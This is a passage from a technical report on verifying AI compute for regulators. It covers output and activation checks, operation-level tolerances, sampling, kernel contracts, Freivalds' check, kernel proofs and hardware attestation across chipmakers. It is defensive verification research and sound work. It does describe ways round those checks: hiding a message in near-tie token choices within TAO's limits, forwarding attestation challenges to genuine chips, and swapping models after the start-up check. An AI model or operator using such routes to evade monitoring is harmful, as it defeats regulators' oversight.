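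Checking a model's internal values reveals a substitution sooner than checking its output tokens. In Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a short numerical summary of the model's internal state, and the verifier computes its own summary and measures the distance between them. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. A valid summary shows that someone ran the approved model on the text, but not that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text and then run it through the model.

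Tolerances also miss some changes that matter to a verifier looking for hidden work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes tests that repeated work from one type of NVIDIA chip on another without emulation. Switching between two 4-bit weight formats produced differences more than 20 times as large as those between the chip types, so it was easy to detect. The effects of changing the batch size or the number of chips could not be distinguished from the differences between chip types. An undeclared request in a batch would probably go undetected too.

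### Limits for each operation

TAO applies a tolerance to each operation in the model rather than to the final answer. One way to set it is to calculate the largest possible rounding error. For a sum of *n* numbers, the error is at most *γ* times the sum of their absolute values, where

*γ* = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)

and *u* is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 6 × 10^−8 in FP32. For 4,096 numbers, *γ* is about 0.00024. Some errors are upward and some downward, so they partly cancel, and a bound that holds with more than 99.9% probability is only about 0.000015. Even these bounds are generous. In language models, the differences between real chips were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

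Yao and colleagues therefore also set limits from measurements. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of NVIDIA GPU, using FP32, and recorded how much the results of each operation differed between every pair of chips. They set the limits at three times the largest differences, as a safety margin. If a provider's result exceeds these limits, a search like Verde's narrows the dispute to one operation. If the result of that operation is outside its theoretical bound, it counts as fraud. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operation and votes according to the tighter measured limits. This works only if most of the committee's members are honest.

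The team then attacked its own system by making small changes to a model's internal values, trying to change the prediction without exceeding any limit. With the measured limits, no attack succeeded on an image classifier or on two language models, and 1,000 inputs processed without tampering raised no false alarms. With the 99.9% theoretical bound alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded.

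These attacks were harder than some that a real cheater would attempt, because the attacker had to promote a token from well down the list. Even in the easiest group for Qwen3-8B, the target trailed the leading token by about 18 points on average. Under the tightest limits, failed attacks still reduced the target's gap by about 0.8 points. Cooper and colleagues found that the two leading tokens are within 0.1 points of each other at about 1% of positions. An attacker could probably reverse many of these near-ties without breaking TAO's limits, which would be enough to hide a message in the choice of tokens.

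### How many records to check

No verifier can afford to repeat everything a large service computes. If the prover has falsified a fraction *p* of its records and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in 1,000 is false (*p* = 0.001) and the verifier checks 3,200, *P* is about 96%. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than *k*, so a huge service needs about as many checks as a moderately large one. The verifier needs more checks if the prover cheats less often. If only one record in 10,000 is false, it has to check 32,000 to reach the same *P*.

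The formula assumes that the verifier draws each record independently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* gets its sample of 3,200 by drawing 50 batches of 64 requests. If the prover cheats on whole batches, and one batch in 1,000 is false, the verifier has effectively made only 50 draws. *P* is then 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. By the deterrence formula given at the start, a 5% chance of detection deters a prover only if it would lose more than 19 times as much by being caught as it gains by cheating. With a 96% chance, a loss of about a twentieth of the gain would be enough.

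A better plan is to draw 3,200 different batches and check one request from each. In the paper's experiments, the result depended on the number of other requests in the batch but not on their text. An emulator could therefore compute the chosen request alone, while a verifier using a GPU would have to fill the rest of the batch with dummy requests. But in some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests can influence which sub-networks a token uses, so the verifier would need the whole batch.

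False alarms make sampling much less effective when the verifier accepts results within a tolerance. Suppose each of the 3,200 checks has a 1% chance of flagging an honest record. An honest prover would then trigger about 32 alarms. Cheating on one record in 1,000 would add about three more, fewer than the five or six by which the total typically varies by chance. A tolerance test can catch a company that always serves a cheaper model, because the evidence accumulates over thousands of tokens. To catch a prover that cheats rarely, the verifier needs a test with almost no false alarms, such as an exact match.

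### Results beyond NVIDIA, and for training

All the chips in these experiments were NVIDIA's.

| Source | Method | Chips tested | Work repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | Same order of addition | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | Inference and training on one GPU |
| Cooper and colleagues | Same order of addition | A100, L40S, H100 | Inference on one GPU |
| Alves and colleagues | Same chip and frozen software | H100 (the A100 did not match) | Inference |
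| *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* | Emulation on CPUs | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | Inference |
| Badash and colleagues | Emulation on CPUs | Three generations, including the A100 and H100 | Matrix multiplication |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Tolerance for tokens or internal values | A100, H200 | Inference |
| Yao and colleagues | Tolerance for each operation | RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100, H100 | Inference |

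None of these studies tested a Huawei Ascend, Google TPU or Amazon Trainium chip. The closest evidence for Huawei is the five-chip comparison by Wen and colleagues, which did not involve a dishonest prover. To emulate an Ascend chip, researchers would have to work out the rules of its matrix units, record its approximations of functions such as exponentials, and learn how Huawei's software chooses kernels. They have already measured the matrix units of AMD's MI200 and MI300 chips, so that first step isn't limited to NVIDIA hardware.

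Training is harder to repeat than inference. Verde's tests included training, but on one GPU at a time, while developers train large models on thousands. When many chips combine their results after each step, they must also do so in the same order in both runs, and Arun and colleagues leave this to future work. Atomic adds are another obstacle, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* notes that deterministic replacements exist and that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and faults easier to reproduce. A developer that uses them could let a verifier repeat short stretches of training between saved states, but the verifier would need enough suitable chips to run the model.

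For the company with the Huawei service, the regulator's most practical option is to obtain its own Ascend chips and rerun sampled requests under the recorded conditions. It is uncertain whether the outputs would match bit for bit, because the experiments that showed such matches on NVIDIA chips did not include Huawei's software. Since the regulator and the company would both be using Huawei chips, the check would also miss any fault or hidden function the chips share.

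## Written specifications of what a chip should compute

To find a fault that all Ascend chips share, a regulator needs a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the chips themselves. Chipmakers rarely write one down. They may state only that a kernel "supports FP8", the name for a family of 8-bit number formats. Veit describes four kernels that all fit this claim:

1. One reads numbers in E4M3, an FP8 format with finer steps, keeps its running totals in FP16 and returns E4M3.
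2. One reads E5M2, an FP8 format with a wider range, keeps its totals in FP32 and returns BF16.
3. One reads E4M3, keeps its totals in FP32 and returns E4M3, but silently switches to BF16 for matrices of an awkward shape.
4. One is an attention kernel that reads either format, computes its exponentials in FP32 and returns E4M3.

The four kernels' results agree only to within about 1%. A tester who required agreement to one part in 100,000 would report three of the four as faulty, and which three would depend on which kernel the tester used as the reference. Veit also says this vagueness suits vendors, because they can change how a kernel adds numbers without contradicting anything they have published.

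### The parts of a kernel contract

Veit's remedy is a kernel contract with eight parts. The table has a plain-language version of one of Veit's examples, which covers the accuracy of FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel for NVIDIA chips.

| Part | Content for the attention kernel |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C-FA3-NUM |
| Scope | Attention computed in a single kernel |
| Precondition | Finite inputs in E4M3 or BF16, with 64, 128 or 256 numbers per token in each attention head |
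| Postcondition | Every output number is close to the reference |
| Tolerance | A relative error of 0.5% for E4M3 and 0.1% for BF16 |
| Reference | The same calculation in FP32, with a fixed order of addition |
| Measurement | 1,024 random inputs per configuration; the largest error must stay below the tolerance |
| Violation signature | Errors above the tolerance in more than 1% of samples, usually where attention scores are large |

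Separate contracts cover permitted input sizes and repeatability. One requires a kernel to report an error if it receives 96 numbers per token, and the other requires 100 runs on the same input to give identical bits. The separation matters because a kernel that uses atomic adds can be accurate enough but not repeatable.

Two laboratories applying the example could still reach different verdicts on a kernel that exceeded the tolerance in 0.5% of samples, because it would fail the measurement without showing the violation signature.

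### Where the tolerance comes from

Veit rejects tolerances copied from the measured error of an existing product as circular, because they only test whether a chip is at least as accurate as that product, whatever accuracy users need. Veit instead derives tolerances from the number format. For a simple operation, Veit permits a relative error of about *ε*, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. For a sum of *N* numbers, the tolerance is *ε* log₂ *N*, because adding numbers in pairs takes log₂ *N* rounds and each round can add a rounding error. In FP32, *ε* is about 1.2 × 10^−7, so a sum of 4,096 numbers, which takes 12 rounds, has a tolerance of about 1.4 × 10^−6.

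The attention contract doesn't follow this rule. E4M3 keeps four significant binary digits, so rounding once can change a number by up to 6.25%, which is 12.5 times the contract's tolerance. Averaging many FP8 numbers can make the output more accurate than any one of them, because their errors partly cancel, but a kernel that returned its output in FP8 could not meet the tolerance. The contract doesn't specify the output format. The BF16 tolerance has the same problem. BF16 rounds 257 to 256, an error of 0.4%, which is four times what the contract allows.

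Veit lists the inputs to the derivation but doesn't show the calculation. The FP8 tolerance is about twice the 0.23% error that FlashAttention-3 reported on an H100, so it may be based more on that product than Veit's own principle permits.

Veit also requires proof that each contract can detect bad kernels. The contract's author must supply a good kernel, an obviously broken one, and a plausible bad one that passes ordinary tests but violates the contract. For attention, the plausible bad kernel computes its exponentials in FP16 instead of FP32, which works on ordinary inputs but fails when attention scores are large. If the measurement can't separate this kernel from the good one, the author has to change the contract or the measurement. This requirement is useful, and it exposes another weakness in the example contract, which doesn't specify the distribution of the random inputs. A test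 with 1,024 small inputs might never trigger the FP16 fault.

Testing every combination would take 90,000 cases by Veit's count, for 100 kernels on five makers' software, with three versions, four number formats, five classes of shape and three levels of load. Most of these cases are irrelevant to any given contract. A rule about invalid positions in an array, for example, needs testing in only one number format. Veit still recommends repeating the tests for six of the 12 classes of contract after every software update.

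### Lost precision on Ascend and invalid positions on AMD

Wen and colleagues found that most operations on Huawei's Ascend 910B can't handle 64-bit floating-point numbers. Some stop with an error, while others, including conversion between data formats, may silently use a shorter, less precise format. Apple's software always stops with an error.

Veit relates this to a contract that requires a kernel to keep its declared precision while it adds. In Veit's hypothetical example, a test gives 1,024 inputs at the edge of FP16's range, which ends at 65,504, to an FP8 kernel that declares FP32 totals. A conforming kernel matches the reference to within one part in 100,000, while one that actually keeps its totals in FP16 gets stuck at the limit. The maker can then fix the kernel, document the behaviour or narrow its claim. Wen and colleagues didn't report an FP8 kernel that behaves this way on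 Ascend, and a test of running totals would miss the conversion fault they did find. That fault needs its own contract, requiring the output to have the format the program requested.

The AMD case concerns programs that try to read a position outside an array, such as the 60th item in a list of 48. In the five-chip experiment, AMD's MI300X reported about 1,700 fewer such errors than NVIDIA's and Intel's chips. The affected models ran to the end and gave results that could look correct. Under Veit's contract, the maker declares one of four policies: stop with an error, use the nearest valid position, return zero, or leave the result undefined. Veit concludes that AMD's chip follows none of them, although Wen and colleagues didn't report which values it returned. AMD could satisfy the contract just by declaring the result undefined. Customers would then at least know they have to check positions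 themselves.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes 64 threads reading from a 48-number array in a chip's fast shared memory. On three generations of NVIDIA chips, the 16 reads outside the array returned zero and raised no error.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Contract tests examine a kernel before anyone relies on it, while a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks matrix multiplications after the chip has done them. Matrix multiplication runs mainly on the chip's matrix units. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) attributes over 90% of the computation in frontier AI workloads to those units.

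To check a prover's claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *x* of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by *B*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares the outcome with *Cx*. If *C* is right, the two must be equal.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover reports a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *x* = (1, 1), *Bx* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Bx*) is (41, 93), but *Cx* is (41, 94), so the verifier detects the error. With *x* = (1, 0), *A*(*Bx*) and *Cx* are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error, because the zero multiplies the column that contains it.

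For matrices of any size, a check with one random vector *x* misses a wrong product at most half the time. If a column of the product contains a wrong entry, the check multiplies that column by one entry of *x*, which is 0 or 1. Whatever the other entries of *x* are, at most one of those two values can make the errors cancel. After checks with *k* independent vectors, the chance that all of them miss is at most 2^−*k*, which is less than one in a million for 20 vectors.

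Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in the ordinary way takes 2 × 16,384³, or about 8.8 trillion, operations. Checking the product with one vector takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, at 2 × 16,384² operations each, or about 1.6 billion in total. Using twenty vectors takes about 32 billion, or 0.37% of the work of repeating the matrix multiplication. The verifier still needs all three matrices, each about a gigabyte in FP32, so the method doesn't reduce data transfer.

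The prover must commit to *C* before it learns *x*. Otherwise it could put its errors where *x* has zeros. For the same reason, the checksums that engineers use against hardware faults are a poor defence against cheating. They compare fixed sums over rows or columns, which catches most accidental errors, but a prover who knows the sums can choose errors that cancel out. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites a kernel that uses such checksums with an average overhead of 8.89% over NVIDIA's library.

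### What rounding does to the check

With rounded arithmetic, *A*(*Bx*) and *Cx* differ slightly even when the prover is honest. One solution is to convert the inputs and weights to integers, which makes the arithmetic exact. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) points out that this fails in the part of attention that follows the exponentials if the GPU computes the exponentials in floating point. The verifier can instead accept any difference below a small tolerance *ε*, but then the one-in-a-million guarantee no longer covers small errors.

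*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) replaces the zeros and ones with random numbers from a normal distribution. If one entry of *C* is wrong by *σ*, each comparison shifts by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*. Leaving aside the ordinary rounding errors, the chance that *k* vectors all miss the error is

*P* = (2Φ(*ε*/*σ*) − 1)^*k*

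where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20 vectors, an error ten times the tolerance has about one chance in 10^22 of escaping. An error equal to the tolerance escapes about once in 2,000 tries, and an error a third as large escapes 95% of the time.

Veit found a similar blind spot in Ashiba Research's open-source checker by corrupting one number in a matrix product, with 40 trials at each error size. The checker missed all errors at half its threshold or less. It caught 60–82% of those at the threshold, depending on the chip, and all of those at 1.5 times the threshold or more. The threshold grows with the size of the whole result, so the checker can miss a large error in one entry of a large matrix.

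Veit also measured how much time the check adds to a multiplication when it uses 10 vectors.

| Matrix size | Number format | NVIDIA H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | FP32 | 185% | 330% |
| 4,096 | FP32 | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| 16,384 | FP32 | 1.06% | 1.25% |
| 32,768 | FP32 | 0.48% | 0.59% |
| 32,768 | BF16 | 2.69% | 1.55% |

The operation count predicts an overhead of only 0.18% for 10 vectors at size 16,384. The measured overhead is six or seven times that, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory when it multiplies a large matrix by a few vectors. The checker already handles all 10 vectors together, which was 3 to 17 times faster than handling them one at a time. The BF16 row is the closest to normal use. The company's product page, Ashiba Compute, advertises an overhead of roughly 0.4% for a 4,096-size FP16 product on an H100. Veit's own table gives 8.1% for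 that size in FP32, and the overhead was higher in the 16-bit format Veit measured, so the advertised figure looks far too low.

Developers may accept an overhead of a few per cent for a check that protects their own training. Veit cites six interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, on about 16,000 H100s, that Meta attributed to hardware silently corrupting data. It would be easier for a verifier to ask for a check that developers already run for this reason.

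### Proving a kernel correct

Tests can be much weaker than they look. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks for AI systems that write kernels, compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's on a few random inputs. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) examines its test for softmax, the function that attention uses to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. The test spreads this total over 393,216 numbers, so no correct output can exceed about 7 × 10^−6, but it accepts errors of up to 10^−4. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes, and one that skipped half of its outputs also passed.

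The same suite rejected a correct textbook matrix multiplication kernel, whose results differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. The kernel added its products from left to right, while PyTorch added them in a different order. When Martínez and Sorensen added a standard correction for lost digits and changed nothing else, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

One proposal is that kernels should come with proofs. In Kuiper, a language by Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues (2026), a programmer writes a kernel together with a mathematical statement of what it computes and the steps of a proof. A program checks the proof and then translates the kernel into NVIDIA's CUDA. The proof covers every permitted input, so it rules out wrong positions, forgotten terms and interfering threads. It also rules out hidden triggers, where code behaves correctly until a secret value appears in the input. Martínez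 and Sorensen had AI agents write verified kernels for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level, with human review.

Proofs take a lot of code. Kuiper's fastest matrix multiplication has 2,738 lines of source and proof for 137 lines of CUDA. It reached 87% of the speed of NVIDIA's library on a consumer RTX 3050 but only about 40% on an A100, where it lacks some optimisations.

For most kernels, the proof also ignores rounding. It shows that the result would be right if the chip calculated with exact real numbers, but it doesn't limit the actual error. The left-to-right multiplication and the corrected one satisfy the same specification. Martínez and Sorensen report exact specifications for 14 of their 100 kernels, though their appendix marks 22 as exact. The other specifications are approximate, including those for every matrix multiplication.

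Driscoll and colleagues' program, Volta, checks whether two compiled NVIDIA kernels are equivalent, without needing a proof from the programmer. It runs both with symbols in place of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. For example, a simple softmax kernel computes e^(*x*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*x*ⱼ). A faster one first subtracts the largest input, *M*, and computes e^(*x*ᵢ − *M*) / Σ e^(*x*ⱼ − *M*). The factor e^(−*M*) cancels, so Volta accepts them as equivalent even though their rounding differs. It took less than three minutes on each pair, including kernels written by AI. It also found threads interfering with one another in three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three rely on behaviour that NVIDIA later dropped.

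Volta treats a conversion between number formats as no change, so it would accept an NVIDIA kernel that silently shortened its numbers, as Ascend's conversion operation does. A contract test with well-chosen inputs would reject such a kernel. Volta also needs fixed matrix sizes and can't handle the sorting step that a mixture-of-experts model uses to choose its sub-networks.

Both approaches assume that the chip behaves as they model it. No official mathematical description of CUDA or of NVIDIA's hardware exists, so Martínez and colleagues built theirs from the documentation, which doesn't specify the order in which the matrix units add. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* could supply some of the missing detail. It refines software models of four chips, from the V100 to the B200, until they match the hardware bit for bit on 10 million random inputs. A proof based on these models would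 still depend on those tests. Kuiper and Volta both work with NVIDIA code, so someone would have to build a comparable model for Huawei's chips first.

### Whose behaviour counts as correct

A contract's reference can be a more precise calculation, a mathematical property such as repeatability, or another maker's chip. Wen and colleagues chose NVIDIA's H200 because so many data centres use it. On some numerically unstable inputs, two operations returned infinity on AMD's and Intel's chips and "not a number" on NVIDIA's. Because the H200 was the reference, the AMD and Intel results counted as deviations even though they matched each other.

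NVIDIA's behaviour can become the norm without anyone deciding that it should. KernelBench takes its reference results from NVIDIA hardware. Veit's attention contract takes its permitted sizes from a kernel for NVIDIA chips. It also allows the E4M3 number format but not Huawei's HiF8, so an Ascend kernel that used HiF8 would not comply, however accurate it was.

Results on NVIDIA chips also depend on the settings. On the newer chips, the programming language Triton by default shortens FP32 inputs from 23 fraction bits to 10 before multiplying them. Martínez and Sorensen found five matrix kernels that failed KernelBench for this reason and passed when set to full precision. They consider both settings defensible, so a reference has to specify the setting as well as the chip.

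A more precise calculation on an ordinary processor can serve as a reference that favours no chipmaker. Veit compared FP32 products on the H100 and the MI300X with exact 64-bit results for matrices of size 16,384, whose entries were typically around 128. On both chips the average error was about 0.0002 and the largest about 0.005. This is good evidence that one tolerance could apply to both makers' chips for this operation. But extra precision doesn't help where no right answer exists, as when a program divides an integer by zero. For such cases governments would have to agree on a rule, or require each maker to declare what its chip does. Veit expects independent certification bodies to apply the contracts, which leaves open who would write them.

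### What the operator runs after the test

If Huawei published contracts for its kernels, the company with the Ascend service could no longer blame rounding for an error far beyond the declared tolerance. This would strengthen the regulator's case in a dispute, but the regulator could infer little about the company's later conduct from a passed test.

A dishonest supplier could build a hidden trigger into a kernel. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit pattern, a laboratory that tried a billion random patterns would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. Veit lists verifying numerical contracts against an adversary, rather than measuring on samples, as an open problem. A machine-checked proof would rule out the trigger in the verified kernel, but the supplier could submit that kernel for approval and run a different one for its customers.

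Freivalds' check comes closer to the company's real work because it can use matrices from a customer's request, provided the regulator chooses the request after the company has committed to its records. It could also help the referee in a dispute that Verde or TAO has narrowed to one matrix multiplication, since it needs far less computing power than repeating the multiplication. But it can only confirm that *C* is close to the product of *A* and *B*. The regulator still has to compare *B* with the approved weights and establish that the company used this calculation to produce the customer's answer.

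A hash can identify the exact kernel that passed a test or was proved correct. But a company could give a regulator that hash and then load different software, and the regulator would need evidence from the machine itself to detect the change.

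## Proving which chip is running and what software it has loaded

A machine can supply such evidence through remote attestation. A protected part of the hardware records what software has loaded and signs the record so that someone elsewhere can check it. This could help the regulator link the approved kernels and model file to the service the company actually runs. But the hardware signs with a secret key inside the chip, so the regulator also has to trust whoever put the key there.

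Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the roles in such a check. Their document, known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its five authors include employees of Huawei, Intel and Microsoft. In the regulator's case, the roles are:

- Attester: the company's machine, which produces evidence about itself.
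- Endorser: usually the chipmaker, which vouches for the machine's keys and measuring circuits.
- Reference Value Provider: usually the chipmaker again, which publishes the hashes of genuine software.
- Verifier: whoever compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result.
- Relying Party: the regulator, who decides what to do about the result.

One organisation can fill several roles. For example, NVIDIA vouches for its own chips, publishes their reference values and runs a service that checks them. The regulator can be both the Verifier and the Relying Party.

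The result can reach the regulator in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the company gets the result from a Verifier and shows it to the regulator, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the company gives the regulator the evidence, and the regulator passes it to a Verifier. A regulator who doubts the chipmaker's checking service should prefer the background-check model, which lets the regulator choose another Verifier or examine the evidence directly.

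### From the factory key to the signed report

1. At the factory, the maker puts a private signing key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. NVIDIA sets the key in fuses, tiny circuit elements that the factory can change only once. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software can read it.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control. Code in permanent memory measures the bootloader, for example, and the bootloader measures the operating system.
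3. The regulator sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurements together with this number. A report that the company saved before it changed the software would contain the wrong number.
5. The Verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The regulator applies its own rules to the result.

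Software that loads later must not be able to rewrite the record of what loaded earlier. One common solution is a register that software can add to but can't set. When a component with hash *m* is about to load, the register's value changes from *R* to

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A tampered bootloader's hash enters the register before the bootloader gets control. To hide it, the bootloader would have to find an input that brings the register back to the expected value, which is impractical with a secure hash.

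Nothing measures the first component in this chain. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "roots of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because they produce no evidence about themselves.

The measurements cover less of a system than users may assume. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that attestation still passed after they altered NVIDIA's driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and fuses, but not of the driver, which runs on the server's main processor. That processor has to attest to the driver separately, so NVIDIA's checking service combines the GPU's report with one from an Intel or AMD processor.

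A service could also pass attestation and later load a different model, since the check is typically done only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA. To close this gap, the measured software would have to hash every model it loads and include the hash in later reports. The regulator would also have to read that software's source code to check that it can't skip this step.

### What each maker's system can prove

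The table is based mainly on the makers' own descriptions.

| Hardware | What the system reports | Who can check it | Coverage of several chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Signed measurements of firmware and fuses, plus a report from the main processor | Anyone, through NVIDIA's service or local software | 8 GPUs in a Blackwell server, 72 in a Vera Rubin rack |
| AMD MI455X | Signed device identity and measurements | Anyone with AMD's certificates and reference values | Encrypted links among up to 72 GPUs |
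| Intel Gaudi 2 and 3 | A message that secure firmware is on | The operator, at the machine | The message does not describe links between chips |
| Google TPUs | Measurements from the first changeable code up to the operating system | Google, with outside inspection planned | Servers check one another before they exchange data |
| Amazon servers with the Nitro system | A signed hash of the software image | Anyone with Amazon's root certificate | One virtual machine |

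NVIDIA discloses the most. Its *Architecture Overview* describes a public store of signed reference values, a service that compares a chip's evidence with them, and a way for customers to run the comparison on their own computers. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields of a result, which include the driver and firmware versions and whether the random number and the measurements each matched.

NVIDIA developed attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's program and data even from the machine's operator. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal speed with this protection on, but only two of its 14 tests of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on B300 chips reached that figure. Throughput in the tests fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. Even the largest loss is small compared with the slowdown from RepOps, the library that gives identical results on different GPUs.

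According to AMD (2026), its newer chips use DICE, a method in which a chip derives its keys from a factory secret and the hash of the first software it loads. Altered firmware therefore produces different keys and can't sign as the original. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* promises "continuous attestation at every layer" of its 72-GPU Helios rack, which would narrow the gap left by checking only at start-up. However, AMD supplies Helios as a design that other companies use to build their own racks, so a regulator may need reference values from those companies too.

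Intel's instructions for its Gaudi accelerators are much less useful to an outsider. They give a command that prints whether secure firmware is enabled and whether the keys are valid. This helps an operator find a badly configured chip, but a dishonest operator could type the same text by hand. Intel offers stronger checks for its main processors. When an NVIDIA GPU is attached, Intel and NVIDIA each run a Verifier for their own hardware.

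Google designs the TPUs, runs the data centres and holds the reference values. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service for personal data in which a user's device connects only to servers that hold a key Google issues after its own internal check. Google publishes hashes of the service's application software, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and some components. But in November 2025 Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. For a user who doesn't trust Google, the check therefore adds little to the outside review.

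Amazon makes AI chips and also operates them. Its Nitro hardware, which isolates customers' virtual machines, can sign a hash of the software image that a virtual machine started from. To learn about Amazon's Trainium accelerators from that signature, a regulator would also need signed evidence linking the image to the particular chips attached to the machine. Huawei makes the Ascend accelerators and the Kunpeng processors that often control them, so a regulator may depend on Huawei alone for evidence about a whole server.

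### From one rack to a cluster

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks of 72, and valid reports from every rack would not show how the racks are connected. They would not even prove that each answer came from the right chip, because an operator could forward a challenge meant for an altered GPU to a genuine one elsewhere. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, list tying components together as an open problem.

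Encrypted links help if each chip accepts data only from chips whose attestation reports have passed verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such links to establish which accelerators form a cluster. AMD makes link encryption optional on the MI455X. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers encrypt the links between GPUs. Its earlier Hopper servers can attest eight GPUs and four switches as a group, but in that mode they leave the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance.

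Attestation already works across hardware from several makers when they cooperate. In June 2026 Apple began extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a system with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, running on open-source host software that outsiders can inspect. InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google's. This makes customers less dependent on Google, but all five companies are American, so it helps much less if a government fears American pressure on chipmakers.

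Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, also offers its customers assurance that depends on the keys of an American company, NVIDIA. It tells them how to obtain a signed attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU and compare the measurements with reference values.

### Shared protocols and an open root of trust

Many of these systems use SPDM, a protocol from the industry standards body DMTF. It lets one component query another, such as a server's processor querying a GPU. The two first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The queried device sends its certificates, the requester sends a random number, and the device returns signed measurements. They can then set up an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's GPUs, switches and network cards support SPDM, and so does AMD's MI455X.

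Other standards define the file formats. The Entity Attestation Token is a signed package of claims about a device, and CoRIM is a format for reference values. CoRIM is taking longer to finalize. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* follows a draft of CoRIM and warns that the company's files may change when the IETF finishes the specification.

Common formats let a regulator use one program to query several makers' chips and read their reports. In practice the program would need exceptions, because Nertney and Gilson have found inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for acceptance rules. A larger problem is that a false report can follow the format perfectly. If a maker signed a certificate for a key that exists only in ordinary software, the key's owner could produce flawless reports about a chip that doesn't exist. RFC 9334 deliberately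 leaves open how a Verifier decides which keys to trust.

Caliptra reduces this dependence on the maker's word. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 as an open-source root of trust that any chipmaker can build into its processors. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains that Caliptra measures a chip's code and settings, signs the measurements with a protected key and gives the chip a unique identity. Because Caliptra sits inside the processor, attackers can't bypass it by tampering with the circuit board, as they could with a separate security chip.

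Anyone can search Caliptra's published design for a hidden weakness, but the design doesn't show what a factory built. Inspectors would have to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved problem. Caliptra also lets a buyer add a secret after delivery, so that a maker who kept a copy of the factory secret can't impersonate the chip. This doesn't protect a regulator if the buyer and the maker work together.

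The regulator could also examine particular machines and record their public keys, instead of accepting every key the maker certifies. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this narrows trust to specific devices. The regulator would then reject any key the maker later certified for a chip that doesn't exist, but it would still depend on the examination having found any faults in the chips it recorded.

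### China's separate cryptography

China has its own family of cryptographic algorithms, called SM, and generally requires approved cryptography in government systems and critical infrastructure.

| Purpose | China's national standard | Common elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | SM2 | ECDSA, RSA |
| Hashes | SM3 | SHA-256, SHA-384 |
| Encryption | SM4 | AES |
| Security module | Trusted Cryptography Module | Trusted Platform Module (TPM) |

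A TPM is a small security chip, or an equivalent function inside a processor, that stores keys and keeps the kind of register described earlier. China developed the Trusted Cryptography Module for the same job, using its own algorithms.

The mathematics is only a small barrier. The SM algorithms are public, international standards now include them, and OpenSSL, a widely used free cryptography library, supports them. A foreign regulator can therefore check an SM2 signature almost as easily as an ECDSA one. The TPM specification also allows SM algorithms, so one product can support both sets.

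The split still creates work, because SM3 and SHA-256 give unrelated hashes for the same firmware file. A regulator can't check a measurement in one against a reference value in the other, so Huawei would have to publish both hashes or give the regulator the file to hash. SPDM has supported the SM algorithms only since version 1.2, and NVIDIA uses version 1.1 for its switches and network cards.

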